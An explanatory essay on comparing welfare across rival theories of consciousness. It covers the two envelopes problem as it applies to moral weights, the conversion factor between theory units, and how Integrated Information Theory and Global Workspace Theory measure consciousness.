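# Comparing welfare across rival theories of consciousness

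## What does it mean to compare welfare across theories of consciousness?

An intertheoretic comparison of welfare is a claim that an amount of welfare under one theory of consciousness is greater than, equal to or less than an amount under another. People need such comparisons when they weigh the interests of different kinds of beings, such as humans and chickens, without knowing which theory is true. The many theories differ on which beings have experiences and on what makes one experience more intense than another.

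Suppose a donor has enough money to prevent either one human from breaking a leg or a hundred chickens from breaking a leg each. The donor cares only about the pain. On one theory of consciousness, the chicken's pain is a tenth as bad as the human's, so helping the chickens does ten times as much good. On another, it is a two-hundredth as bad, so helping the human does twice as much good. If the donor thinks the two theories are equally likely, which option should they choose?

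Real donors face choices of this kind. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) estimated that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Whether that is an excellent or a poor use of money depends on how much a hen's welfare counts.

### The terms

A being is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) gives an example from his teenage years, when he would twist an ankle while chasing a basketball, notice nothing until the play ended, and then feel a rush of pain, perhaps five seconds after the injury. The pain was a conscious experience, but whatever his nervous system did with the injury during those five seconds probably was not. Muehlhauser defines consciousness by examples like this one because they don't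 commit anyone to a view of what consciousness is made of. Philosophers dispute whether experiences have special "phenomenal" properties, and he thinks that some of their apparent properties are illusions, but he still counts the pain as real. This neutrality matters because a definition that borrowed from one theory would settle the dispute with its rivals in advance.

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A burn has negative valence, a warm bath has positive valence, and the sight of a plain wall has little valence either way. Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. According to hedonism, which Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* adopts as a working assumption, only valenced experiences contribute to welfare, so a hen's welfare is the balance of her good and bad feelings. On other accounts, other things also matter, such as whether a being gets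 what it wants. The donor with the broken legs is a hedonist, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. If a human's welfare can run from +40 to −60 on some scale, the human's range is 100; if a chicken's can run from +5 to −15 on the same scale, the chicken's range is 20. Placing both on the same scale is already a substantial assumption. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* multiplies the range by the lifespan to get a capacity for welfare, the total that an animal could realise over its life. Assessing a single injury requires the range but not the lifespan.

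Moral weight is how much a being's welfare counts relative to that of a reference being, usually a human. If a chicken's weight is 0.01, a hundred chickens count as much as one human. Rethink Priorities uses the phrase more narrowly and equates an animal's moral weight with its capacity for welfare, assuming that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A low weight then means that the animal has less welfare to gain or lose, not that its welfare is discounted because of its species.

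A credence is a degree of belief. Someone who thinks rain and no rain are equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the credence that it is the right one. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Karnofsky wrote, gives an example that uses both ideas. In it, someone has a credence of 0.5 that a chicken's interests should count 1% as much as a human's, and a credence of 0.5 that they should count for nothing. The chicken's expected moral weight is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5%. At that weight, a grant that helps 300,000 chickens has the same expected value as one that helps 1,500 humans, so it is better than a grant that helps 1,000 humans. A grant that helps 100,000 chickens is equivalent to helping only 500 humans, so it is worse.

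### Presence, amount and exchange rate

Discussions of animal minds often fail to separate three questions, one of which is whether a being is conscious at all. Muehlhauser describes a video of a crab that tears off its own claw. The crab looks nonchalant, which suggests to him that it feels nothing, but he adds that a crab in agony may simply look like that. Behavioural evidence tends to be ambiguous in this way, which is one reason to want a theory of consciousness.

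*Theories of consciousness and a life worth living* (Mudrik, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reviews five theories, including the three used as the main cases below. According to Integrated Information Theory (IIT), a system's level of consciousness is a quantity, phi, that depends on how the system's parts connect and on their patterns of activity. According to Global Workspace Theory (GWT), consciousness accompanies the activation of a network that broadcasts information throughout the brain. According to Attention Schema Theory (AST), consciousness is something a brain attributes to itself using an internal model of its own attention.

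These theories give different answers about fish. Mudrik and colleagues read IIT as the most liberal, placing fish on a continuum of consciousness that runs from very simple to very complex nervous systems. AST probably excludes fish, because they probably lack an equivalent of the attention model. GWT may fall in between, depending on whether a fish brain contains a workspace and how complex a workspace has to be.

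A separate question is how much welfare a being has if a given theory is true. Muehlhauser imagines that a fixed amount of money could dramatically improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. Someone certain that all three species are conscious could not decide from that alone which group to help, because two people can agree that a trout feels pain and disagree a hundredfold about how much. Karnofsky likewise argued that Muehlhauser's probabilities of consciousness for different species are not enough to establish their relative weight.

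Accepting a theory of consciousness also doesn't automatically settle how much welfare to attribute to an animal. *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on Reducing Suffering, considers two readings of global workspace theory (GWT). If the bandwidth of the broadcast matters, a small brain may have a lower degree of consciousness, or at least a coarser one. Brain size need not matter if what counts is the power of one coalition of neurons relative to its competitors in the same brain. Someone who accepts GWT still has to choose between these readings before quantifying a chicken's pain.

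Suppose all this work is finished, and researchers know, for each theory, which beings are conscious and how bad each injury is in the theory's own unit. The table illustrates the donor's case with invented numbers for two theories, A and B.

| | One human's broken leg | One chicken's broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| If theory A is true | 10 A-units of suffering | 1 A-unit of suffering |
| If theory B is true | 400 B-units of suffering | 2 B-units of suffering |

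Comparing amounts within a row of the table involves only one theory. The human's injury is as bad as ten chickens' injuries if A is true, and as bad as two hundred if B is true. Comparing amounts in different rows requires an exchange rate between A-units and B-units, which the table does not contain. The 400 in one row need not be a greater amount than the 10 in the other, just as 400 yen is not more money than 10 pounds. How an amount under one theory relates to an amount under another depends on this rate, which even complete answers about presence and amount would not determine.

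Comparing entries down a column means comparing rival accounts of the same event. The two entries for the human describe one pain in one leg, and at most one of them is correct. A bank can exchange yen for pounds because they are two separate sums of money. Here there is no second pain, so nobody can find an exchange rate between A-units and B-units by comparing a pain of 10 A-units with a pain of 400 B-units.

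The donor can make some choices without a rate. The human's injury is worse on both theories if fewer than ten chickens are at stake, and the chickens' injuries are worse on both if more than two hundred are. Between those numbers the theories give opposite rankings, so which option has the higher expected value depends on the rate. With a hundred chickens and equal credence in each theory, helping the chickens has the higher expected value if an A-unit is worth more than about 2.2 B-units, and helping the human does if it is worth less.

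Averaging the ratios from the two theories assumes an exchange rate between their units. The chickens win by ten to one on theory A and lose by two to one on theory B, so they come out ahead if the ratios are averaged in units of human broken legs. Using that unit assumes that a human's broken leg is equally bad whichever theory is true, which in the table amounts to a rate of 40 B-units to the A-unit. That assumption may well be right, but someone who instead held the chicken's injury constant (a rate of 2) would narrowly favour the human. Writers on the subject call this reversal the two envelopes problem. The calculation that gave chickens an expected weight of 0.5% rests on a parallel assumption, because it holds the value of helping a human constant across both possibilities.

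### Origins of the question

The question grew out of an argument about small brains. Tomasik took it up in a forum post, *Sentience and brain size* (2009), and later directed the post's readers to his longer essay. The essay sets out a case for giving larger brains more weight: a surgeon could in principle divide one brain into two individuals, and a larger brain carries out more operations in parallel. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents, and the brain regions that produce pleasure differ in volume by a similar factor, at roughly a cubic centimetre in a human and a cubic millimetre in a rodent.

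The case against depends on how much an experience matters to the animal that has it. In Reducing Suffering's example, Harry, a human, is exercising to music. His brain is producing 500 "I like this" messages when 50 neurons signal pain from his knee, and he barely notices. Sam, a snail, has only 5 "I like this" messages when an experimenter's shock sets off 50 "ouch" messages, and he recoils at once. The two pains are equal if only the number of pain signals counts, but Sam's is far worse if what counts is their strength relative to everything else the animal feels. Tomasik remained undecided and thought no objective fact could settle the matter, because he sees "amount of conscious emotion" as a measure that people choose on moral grounds.

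He also came to think that uncertainty about the measure is hard to handle by ordinary averaging. In a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he credits DanielLC, an online contributor, with pointing out in 2009 that a gamble in favour of small brains can be reversed to favour large ones. He credits Carl Shulman with comparing the puzzle to the two envelopes paradox in 2013.

Muehlhauser wrote his report because Open Philanthropy wanted to know which beings its grants should take into account. He found none of the existing theories of consciousness satisfying, so he relied on evidence that did not depend on any one of them. He tentatively concluded that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be. He left moral weight for later work.

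Karnofsky faced that gap when he tried to divide a budget. He contrasted an animal-inclusive view, on which most of the relevant fish, birds and mammals carry at least 1% of a human's moral weight, with a human-centric view, on which they effectively carry none. One can put the two views on a single scale by using either an improved human life or an improved chicken life as the unit, but these methods have "essentially opposite practical implications". He found the human unit more intuitive but had no principle to justify it, and he allowed that the views might deal in "fundamentally different units of value". The disagreement he had in mind was mostly about morality and method. He saw little room for a human-centric view based on the empirical claim that animals are not conscious.

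In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, MichaelStJules (2024) raised the question for specific theories of consciousness. He asked what facts IIT, GWT and AST could share that would make an amount of welfare under one comparable with an amount under another, if they give incompatible accounts of what consciousness fundamentally is and at most one is true. He had been very sceptical that such comparisons were possible until about December 2023, and parts of the essay began as an argument against them. He ended by proposing that the common ground lies outside the theories, in the human experiences they set out to explain.

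## Why does the answer depend on the unit of measurement?

The donor's choice between one human and a hundred chickens reversed when the unit changed from a human's broken leg to a chicken's. The same reversal occurs in a puzzle about money, where the problem is easier to see.

### Two envelopes

Someone puts a sum of money in one envelope and twice that sum in another, then shuffles them. A player picks one envelope and, before opening it, may swap it for the other. If the chosen envelope contains x, the other contains either 2x or x/2 with equal probability, so its expected value seems to be ½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 1.25x, and the player should swap. But after the swap, the same argument implies that the player should swap back, even though the player has no information that distinguishes the two envelopes.

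Suppose the envelopes contain $50 and $100. A player who holds $50 gains $50 by swapping, and a player who holds $100 loses $50, so swapping gains nothing on average. Each envelope has an expected value of $75. This is easy to miss in the argument for swapping because x, the amount in the player's envelope, is $50 when the other envelope holds twice as much and $100 when it holds half as much. The gain is x and the loss is x/2, but both equal $50.

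In the debate over moral weights, this difficulty is called the pinning problem. The value of a label such as x depends on which possibility is actual, even though the label seems to pick out one fixed value.

Schwitzgebel and Dever give a simpler case of the same mistake in *The Two Envelope Paradox*. An envelope contains $1, $2, $10 or $20, all equally likely. One wager pays the contents, doubled if they are $1 or $2. A second pays the contents, doubled if they are $10 or $20. If x is the amount in the envelope, both wagers offer an even chance of x and an even chance of 2x, so they look equally good. In dollars, however, the first pays $9 on average and the second pays $15.75. To block the mistake, Schwitzgebel and Dever propose that a symbol may appear in an expected-value formula only if it has the same expected value each time it occurs.

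A unit's value can vary without causing errors. People calculate in dollars every day without knowing exactly what a dollar is worth to them. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) shows that the player can safely use the combined contents of the two envelopes as a unit. Each envelope then holds either one third or two thirds of the total, with equal probability, so its expected value is half the total. This gives the right answer because the total is $150 whichever envelope the player holds.

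Ackermans also proves a general condition under which options rank the same in the unit as in dollars. Ackermans divides the possibilities into cases so that, within each case, each option is worth a constant multiple of the unit. If the unit has the same non-zero expected value, z, in every case, then an option's expected value in dollars is z times its expected value in the unit. All the options share the factor z, so the ranking doesn't change. If z differs from case to case, there is no common factor, and the ranking in the unit may be wrong.

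According to Ackermans, treating x as fixed leaves out uncertainty that matters to the choice, even if the envelope contains a definite sum and x therefore stands for a single number. If the smallest possible sum is $1 and the largest is $200, a player who holds $1 gains only $1 by swapping, whereas a player who holds $200 loses $100. A calculation with a fixed x doesn't account for the losses being larger than the gains.

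### Two elephants and a human

In Tomasik's version on Reducing Suffering, two elephants and a human are about to suffer temporary pain. One button spares the human, another spares both elephants, and there is time to press only one. The person choosing has a credence of ½ that every individual counts equally and ½ that individuals count in proportion to their number of neurons. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human.

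If individuals count equally, sparing the two elephants is twice as good as sparing the human. If neurons set the weight, each elephant counts ¼ as much as the human, so sparing both is half as good. With a probability of ½ on each view, the elephants' pain has an expected value of ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25 in units of the human's pain, so the person should spare the elephants. In units of the two elephants' pain, the human's pain is worth ½ if individuals count equally and 2 if neurons set the weight. Its expected value is also 1.25, so the person should spare the human.

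The figure of 23 billion neurons for elephants came from an old version of a Wikipedia list. Tomasik now calls it outdated and keeps it only so that his example still works. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 257 billion neurons for an African elephant, about three times the human average of 86 billion. With the newer count, both theories favour the elephants, so the puzzle disappears.

The problem returns for anyone who thinks that neurons in the cerebellum matter less. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that the trunk's delicate movements may partly explain why the cerebellum is so large. The cerebral cortex has 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant and 16.3 billion in the human. By cortical neurons alone, an elephant counts for about a third of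 a human and two elephants for about 0.69, which is not far from Tomasik's ½. To keep the arithmetic simple, he assumes that each elephant counts for a quarter of a human.

Uncertainty about elephants doesn't always produce a paradox. Tomasik also imagines someone who measures pleasure by the firing of neurons in particular regions of the brain, and who must create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. Researchers have studied human brains in detail and know that the human scores 1. They know less about elephants, and think that the pair is equally likely to score ½ or 2. The elephants' expected score is therefore 1.25, so choosing them over the human gains 0.25 on average. The calculation can't be reversed to favor the human, because the human's measured score is 1 whichever score the elephants have.

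The person at the buttons has no such measurement. Tomasik multiplies every value on the neuron-counting theory by 1,000, which does not change how that theory ranks the options. The expected value of helping the human becomes 500.5, and the expected value of helping the elephants becomes 251. He concludes that the problem has no solution when the uncertainty is moral. This conclusion applies to theories of consciousness only if uncertainty about them is also moral.

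### The conversion factor

A general formula makes the missing information explicit. Let p1 and p2 be the credences in two theories. Let h1 and h2 be the human's welfare at stake under each theory, both in a common unit. Let r1 and r2 be the other being's welfare (or that of a group of beings) as a multiple of the human's. The other being's welfare is then h1·r1 under one theory and h2·r2 under the other, and the ratio of the expected values is

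E(other)/E(human) = (p1·h1·r1 + p2·h2·r2) / (p1·h1 + p2·h2).

Ackermans holds that this ratio of expected values is relevant to a choice and that the expected value of the ratio, p1·r1 + p2·r2, is not a valid guide. The two are equal when the human has the same amount at stake under both theories (h1 = h2). Otherwise, a theory under which the human has more at stake should have more influence on the result, but the expected value of the ratio weights each theory only by its probability.

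Only the relation between h1 and h2 matters. Call h2/h1 the conversion factor, k. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by h1 gives

E(other)/E(human) = (p1·r1 + p2·k·r2) / (p1 + p2·k).

In the elephants case, let theory 1 count individuals and theory 2 count neurons, so r1 = 2 and r2 = ½. With equal credences, the formula becomes (2 + k/2)/(1 + k).

| k | What has the same value under both theories | Value of sparing two elephants, relative to one human |
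|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human's pain | 1.25 |
| 2 | The combined pain of all three | 1 |
| 4 | An elephant's pain | 0.8 |

The top and bottom rows are the two calculations that seemed to contradict each other. Using the human as the unit means assuming that k is 1. Using the elephants as the unit means assuming that k is 4, which makes the human worth 1.25 times the elephants, or the elephants worth 0.8 of the human. Each result follows from its assumption, but k cannot be both 1 and 4.

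The middle row corresponds to the player who measures both envelopes against their total. Tomasik reaches the same tie with a rule that gives the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1 under each theory, though he doesn't endorse the rule in general. The setup of the money case guarantees that the total is the same, but nothing in the elephants case makes the total pain equal under both theories. If a third elephant were in danger, equal totals would require a k of about 2.3 instead of 2. It is hard to see why the number of elephants in danger should affect how the human's pain under one theory compares with the same pain under another.

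Where the theories disagree about which option is better, so that r1 is above 1 and r2 below it, the ranking changes when k reaches

p1(r1 − 1) / [p2(1 − r2)].

This threshold is 2 for Tomasik's elephants, or about 3.2 with the cortical neuron counts. For the donor choosing between one human and a hundred chickens, r1 is 10 and r2 is ½, so the threshold is 18. The donor should help the chickens unless a human's broken leg is more than 18 times as bad if theory B is true as if theory A is true.

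The ratios within each theory contain no information about k, because multiplying every amount under theory 2 by 1,000 makes k 1,000 times larger but leaves r2 unchanged.

A mistaken k has the same effect as a mistaken credence, because p2 and k enter the formula only as a product. In the elephant case, a k of 4 with equal credences gives the same result as a k of 1 with a credence of 80% in counting neurons. If the correct k is 1, someone who casually switches from human to elephant units acts as though they were 80% confident in a theory to which they give a credence of 50%.

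### Humans or chickens as the unit

When the theories disagree by a large factor, the choice of unit can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Karnofsky's two methods for Open Philanthropy are an example. Method A uses improved human lives as its unit. On the animal-inclusive view, a chicken has at least 1% of a human's weight, so a credence above 10% in that view gives a chicken an expected weight of more than 0.1% of a human's. Karnofsky expected this to direct a great deal of money to animals.

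Method B uses improved chicken lives as its unit. An improved human life is worth fewer than 100 of them on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. Under this method, a credence above 10% in the human-centric view has much the same effect as certainty.

Suppose the credences are equal, the animal-inclusive view puts a chicken at exactly 1% of a human, and the astronomical number is a billion. Method A then makes one human worth 200 chickens, while Method B gives ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000,000,000, or about 500 million chickens.

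Karnofsky imagines cage-free reforms that improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, and charities that improve one year of human life by an equivalent amount for $500. At the weight from method A, he calculates that the reforms are 2,500 times as cost-effective as the charities. At the weight from method B, the charities would be about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the reforms.

Method B amounts to setting k at ten million in this example, since a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and a billion on the other. Anyone who uses it is committed to thinking that improving a human life matters ten million times as much if the human-centric view is true as it does if the animal-inclusive view is true. Few people would accept that if asked directly, but choosing chickens as the unit commits them to it without the question coming up. Karnofsky found method A more intuitive for a similar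 reason. It implies that more is at stake in the world as a whole if the animal-inclusive view is true, and he thought this was correct.

Tomasik describes two wagers that support opposite conclusions because they measure value in different units. The first holds the value of a human constant. The world then contains far more value if insects matter as much as humans than if they matter much less, so it seems prudent to act as though they matter equally. The second holds the value of an insect constant. The world then contains far more value if humans matter vastly more than insects than if they matter equally, so it seems just as prudent to act as though humans matter more.

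### Why averages of ratios disagree

Methods A and B disagree because averaging a ratio and then inverting it usually gives a different result from inverting it first and then averaging. The ratio of the elephants' pain to the human's is either 2 or ½, with an average of 1.25. The inverse ratio is either ½ or 2, so its average is also 1.25, not 1/1.25 = 0.8.

The general result is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. For positive numbers, the graph of 1/x is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. The average of 1/x is therefore greater than 1 divided by the average of x, unless x has only one possible value.

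When the ratio between two beings' welfare is uncertain, averaging ratios therefore gives a being less relative weight if it is the unit than if the other being is. Chickens, for example, always get more weight relative to humans when welfare is measured in human units than when it is measured in chicken units. Whether human units give chickens too much weight or chicken units give them too little depends on k.

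A geometric mean avoids the disagreement. For two equally likely ratios, it is the square root of their product, so the elephants' ratio is √(2 × ½) = 1 whichever side provides the unit. But this consistency doesn't show that the answer is right. With equal credences, the geometric mean gives the same result as setting k to √(r1/r2), which is 2 for the elephants and about 4.5 for the donor with a hundred chickens. Nobody has a reason to think the human's pain varies between theories by the square root of the factor by which they disagree about chickens. The method also gives chickens zero weight if any theory with a positive credence does, even a credence of one in a million.

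Health economists face a related choice when they are unsure which inputs to use in a model of a treatment's cost and effect. They can average the cost-effectiveness ratios or divide the average cost by the average effect. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, argue for dividing the averages, which they say follows directly from the theoretical foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis. This matches Ackermans's result but is easier to apply in medicine, where economists can average costs because a dollar is the same unit in every version of the model. Averaging a human's welfare over theories of consciousness first requires a value for k.

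### A unit that may be worth nothing

The "astronomical number" in method B replaces a division by zero. If chickens have no moral weight, no number of improved chicken lives equals one improved human life, and the ratio of human to chicken moral weight is infinite. Any credence above zero in that possibility makes the human's expected value infinite when measured in chicken units.

The same happens to every other being that has positive weight in that case. If pigs matter and chickens don't, then one pig, ten pigs and ten humans all have infinite expected value in chicken units, so the calculation can no longer rank them. For a being that also has no weight, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Ackermans's condition excludes such a unit because it requires the unit to have the same non-zero expected value in every case.

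Replacing the zero with a very small number makes the calculation possible, but the answer then depends on the number chosen. Suppose again that the credences are equal and that the animal-inclusive view gives a chicken 1% of a human's weight. If the zero is replaced with a millionth of a human's weight, one human is worth about 500,000 chickens. If it is replaced with a billionth, one human is worth about 500 million. The substitution also excludes the possibility that chickens feel nothing, which it was supposed to represent.

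A theory can assign zero welfare to the being under comparison without causing difficulty, as long as it doesn't assign zero to the being used as the unit. In human units, the human-centric view adds nothing to the chicken's expected weight, which is an unremarkable 0.5%. Human units would fail only if someone gave credence to a theory on which humans have no welfare.

This is an advantage of human units, but it doesn't establish that k is 1. If every theory under consideration implied that elephants feel pain, elephant units would also avoid division by zero, but they would still give a different ranking from human units. Avoiding division by zero only rules out some units. For example, anyone who gives credence to Attention Schema Theory and thinks that fish lack the attention model it requires cannot use a fish's pain as the unit.

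### Which estimate should change?

A ratio can also mislead because it doesn't show which of the two amounts has changed. Suppose a donor believes that $1,000 given to a tuberculosis charity does five times as much good as the same sum given to a charity that reduces lead exposure. The donor then learns from an infallible source that the true ratio is ten to one. The donor could double their estimate for the tuberculosis charity, halve their estimate for the lead charity, or revise both.

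The choice of unit makes no difference to where the money should go when only one ratio is possible. It does when, according to the source, the ratio is equally likely to be ten to one in favour of the tuberculosis charity or two to one in favour of the lead charity. If we set the tuberculosis charity's good at 10 units in both cases, the lead charity does 1 or 20, an average of 10.5, and is slightly better. If we instead set the lead charity's good at 1 unit in both cases, the tuberculosis charity does 10 or ½, an average of 5.25, and is much better. Participants in the debate over moral weights call this the ratio incorporation problem.

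The donor can solve this problem by finding out why the ratio is uncertain. For example, if nobody knows how many children the lead charity reaches, but the results of tuberculosis treatment are well established, then the estimate for the lead charity should vary and the other should stay fixed. This works because the donor can estimate the good done by each charity separately, and because protecting a child from lead is the same benefit whichever ratio is correct.

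A donor who moves from theory A to theory B now thinks a chicken's broken leg is a two-hundredth as bad as a human's instead of a tenth. They could conclude that the human suffers as much as they had thought and the chicken a twentieth as much, which sets k to 1. They could also conclude that the chicken suffers as much as they had thought and the human twenty times as much, which sets k to 20 and favours helping the human. Or they could divide the change between the two. To decide, they need to know how bad the human's pain is under each theory, independent of the comparison with the chicken, and that depends on what each theory measures.

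## What do the three theories say consciousness is, and what does each one measure?

To compare the human's pain under two theories, the donor needs an amount from each. Integrated Information Theory (IIT) looks like the most promising source because it assigns a number to every conscious system. Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Attention Schema Theory (AST) each describe a mechanism, and it is less clear what in that mechanism comes in degrees. For each theory, the donor would want to know what it says consciousness is, which systems have it, whether it comes in degrees, and what makes an experience good or bad.

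### Integrated Information Theory

IIT starts with features that every experience has and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them, whereas many scientists who study consciousness look for brain activity that accompanies experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) present the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They begin from the claim that experience exists and add five properties that they think no conceivable experience could lack.

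They call these claims axioms, and illustrate them with someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person (intrinsicality). It is specific, because the wall is a wall and is white (information). The person does not experience the left side of the scene separately from the right (integration). The experience has a definite border, because it includes the scene in front of the person but not the wall behind their head (exclusion). It also has structure, because the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room (composition).

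IIT then turns each axiom into a postulate about physical causes. In IIT, something exists physically if it can affect other things and other things can affect it. A conscious system must affect itself, because experience exists for the one who has it. It must do so in a specific way, with a definite border and an internal structure, and as a whole that can't be split into independent parts without loss. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from axioms to postulates as an inference to a good explanation. Because this step isn't a deduction, someone can accept that every experience is unified and still doubt that its physical causes must be similarly unified.

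IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to a system's cause–effect structure, rather than something the structure produces. This structure consists of the causes and effects that the system's parts have within the system, and how these overlap. On this theory, every feature of an experience, including how much a toothache hurts, must therefore correspond to some feature of the structure.

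The calculation starts with small causal links. Suppose unit B always copies the state of unit A one moment later. If A is on, the probability that B will be on is 1. Without any knowledge of A, it would be ½. The strength of A's effect on B is 1 × log₂(1/½) = 1. If B copied A only nine times in ten, the strength would fall to 0.9 × log₂(0.9/½), or about 0.76. Integrated information, written φ (small phi), is the part of an effect that disappears when the system is cut at its weakest point. Here there is only one connection, so cutting it removes the whole effect. In a larger group, the weakest cut may remove very little, and φ is then low however active the units are.

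A group of units adds what IIT calls a distinction to the structure if it has both a cause and an effect within the system that do not reduce to those of its parts. Where the causes or effects of several distinctions overlap, they form a relation. Φ (big phi) is the sum of φ over all of them:

Φ = Σφ(distinctions) + Σφ(relations).

Albantakis and colleagues identify the shape of the structure with the quality of the experience and Φ with its quantity.

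Φ depends heavily on how a system's units are connected. Albantakis and colleagues compare several networks of six units, all with the same unit on and the other five off. In one network the units form a ring, each copying the one before it, and Φ is 7.65. In another, more varied connections produce 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations, and Φ is 6,747, nearly 900 times as high.

In IIT, the exclusion postulate determines which systems are conscious. A human brain contains many overlapping groups of neurons that are integrated to some degree, and they can't all be conscious if each experience has a definite border. The group that is most integrated as a whole is conscious, and any group that overlaps with it is not. In one of the six-unit networks, four of the units form a slightly more integrated whole than all six do, so the four are a conscious entity and the full network is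 not, even though it behaves as a single system when observed from outside.

Albantakis and colleagues think that the conscious part of the human brain is mainly in the posterior cortex. The cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but contributes nothing to consciousness, which they link to its division into weakly connected modules. If they are right, most of an elephant's neurons don't affect how conscious it is, because those neurons are in the cerebellum.

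Under IIT, few things lack consciousness entirely. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain that the theory implies a universe divided without gaps into conscious patches of matter, nearly all of which have only minimal experience. IIT has no threshold of Φ above which a system counts as conscious. Mudrik and colleagues add that anything with a markedly lower Φ than a human brain in dreamless sleep would have negligible consciousness.

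Systems that behave the same way can differ widely in Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small networks that all count to eight. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another 3.64. The third splits into two smaller entities with low Φ, because one of its units sends signals to the others but receives none back. By the same reasoning, a conventional computer could imitate a person perfectly and experience nothing, or almost nothing.

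### The grid objection

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected in 2014 that Φ can be very high in a system that does nothing. Barrett and colleagues explain the objection with a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. Φ grows without limit as the grid grows, even if every gate is inactive. If Φ is the amount of consciousness, a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the theory.

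Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who originated IIT, accepts that an inactive system can have a rich experience. He, Albantakis and colleagues argue that a silent system could experience something like empty space, as long as its units are still able to fire. In a network of five units with a Φ of 10.79, silencing one unit raises Φ somewhat, but disabling it so that it cannot fire reduces Φ to 3.31. A silent unit that could have fired still makes a difference, just as a guard can learn from a silent alarm that the door is shut, but only if the alarm works. They also think that grids of neurons in the posterior cortex account for our own experience of space, which gives them a reason to expect a grid to have a similar experience. Their reply is consistent, but accepting it means trusting the theory over a strong intuition in a case that nobody can check.

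Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ does not amount to a great deal of consciousness. An inactive grid experiences an empty expanse, and the contents of its experience never change. They suggest describing a system's consciousness over time with several measures, such as the average of Φ, the variation in its contents and the complexity of its structure. The grid has a high average Φ, but no variation and minimal complexity. This makes the example less troubling, though they allow that it may still seem counterintuitive for the grid to be conscious at all. Φ then no longer provides a single amount of consciousness, so anyone comparing welfare would have to decide how much each measure counts.

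Nobody can calculate Φ for a human or a hen. Albantakis and colleagues say the calculation takes too many steps, which limits a full analysis to idealised systems of a few units. Barrett and colleagues argue that the problem is deeper, because the formula requires the probability of a system's next state given its present state alone. A brain's next state generally depends on its earlier states too, so the formula has no defined answer for brains, and a faster computer would not change that.

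Instead of measuring Φ, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors can use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues liken this to using gross domestic product as a guide to living standards. The measure is informative, but no formula connects it to Φ, so the donor can't use it to work out that a human has, say, twenty times the Φ of a hen.

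Even if we knew a system's Φ, we could not infer from it the valence of the system's experiences, meaning how good or bad they feel. Albantakis and colleagues list affect among the features that an experience can lack, so none of IIT's axioms concerns good or bad feelings. Researchers have used the theory to explain why space feels extended, by appeal to grids of neurons, and why time seems to flow, by appeal to directed chains of neurons. Barrett and colleagues mention further work on colour and concepts, but find it hard to see how IIT could capture the capacity for suffering.

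### Global Workspace Theory

According to GWT, whether information is conscious depends on what the brain does with it. Many specialised processes run at once without any experience. When one piece of information wins attention, the workspace amplifies it and broadcasts it to the other processes, so the person can name it, remember it and act on it deliberately. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who defends the neuronal version of GWT, calls consciousness a computational property and identifies global availability as the key difference between conscious and unconscious processes.

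Muehlhauser's twisted ankle fits this account. The basketball occupied his workspace, which handles one thing at a time, and the pain began when information about the ankle entered it. Dehaene cites laboratory versions of this effect, in which people attending to something else become conscious of even a powerful stimulus late or not at all.

In the neuronal version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long connections, spread across the prefrontal and parietal cortex and related areas. When new information enters, some of these neurons suddenly become active and inhibit the rest, and the resulting pattern lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Dehaene calls this ignition and compares it to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water.

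Any system with such a workspace would be conscious, and Dehaene thinks a machine could in principle have one. He believes humans share the basic mechanism with other species, including monkeys and crows, although some symbolic thoughts may be uniquely human. Octopuses are highly intelligent but have no prefrontal or parietal cortex, and Mudrik and colleagues, in their earlier review, leave open whether octopuses have evolved a different kind of workspace.

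### Is conscious access all-or-none?

Whether GWT allows for degrees of consciousness depends partly on whether information can get halfway into the workspace. In attentional-blink experiments, people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images and often miss the second if it comes shortly after the first. If access were graded, people should often half-see the second target. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes the results as bimodal, meaning that people tend either to see the second target or to miss it, with little in between. The paper also cites masking experiments, in which another image shown close in time to the target can prevent people from seeing it. As conditions improve, late brain responses rise sharply at the point where people start to see the target.

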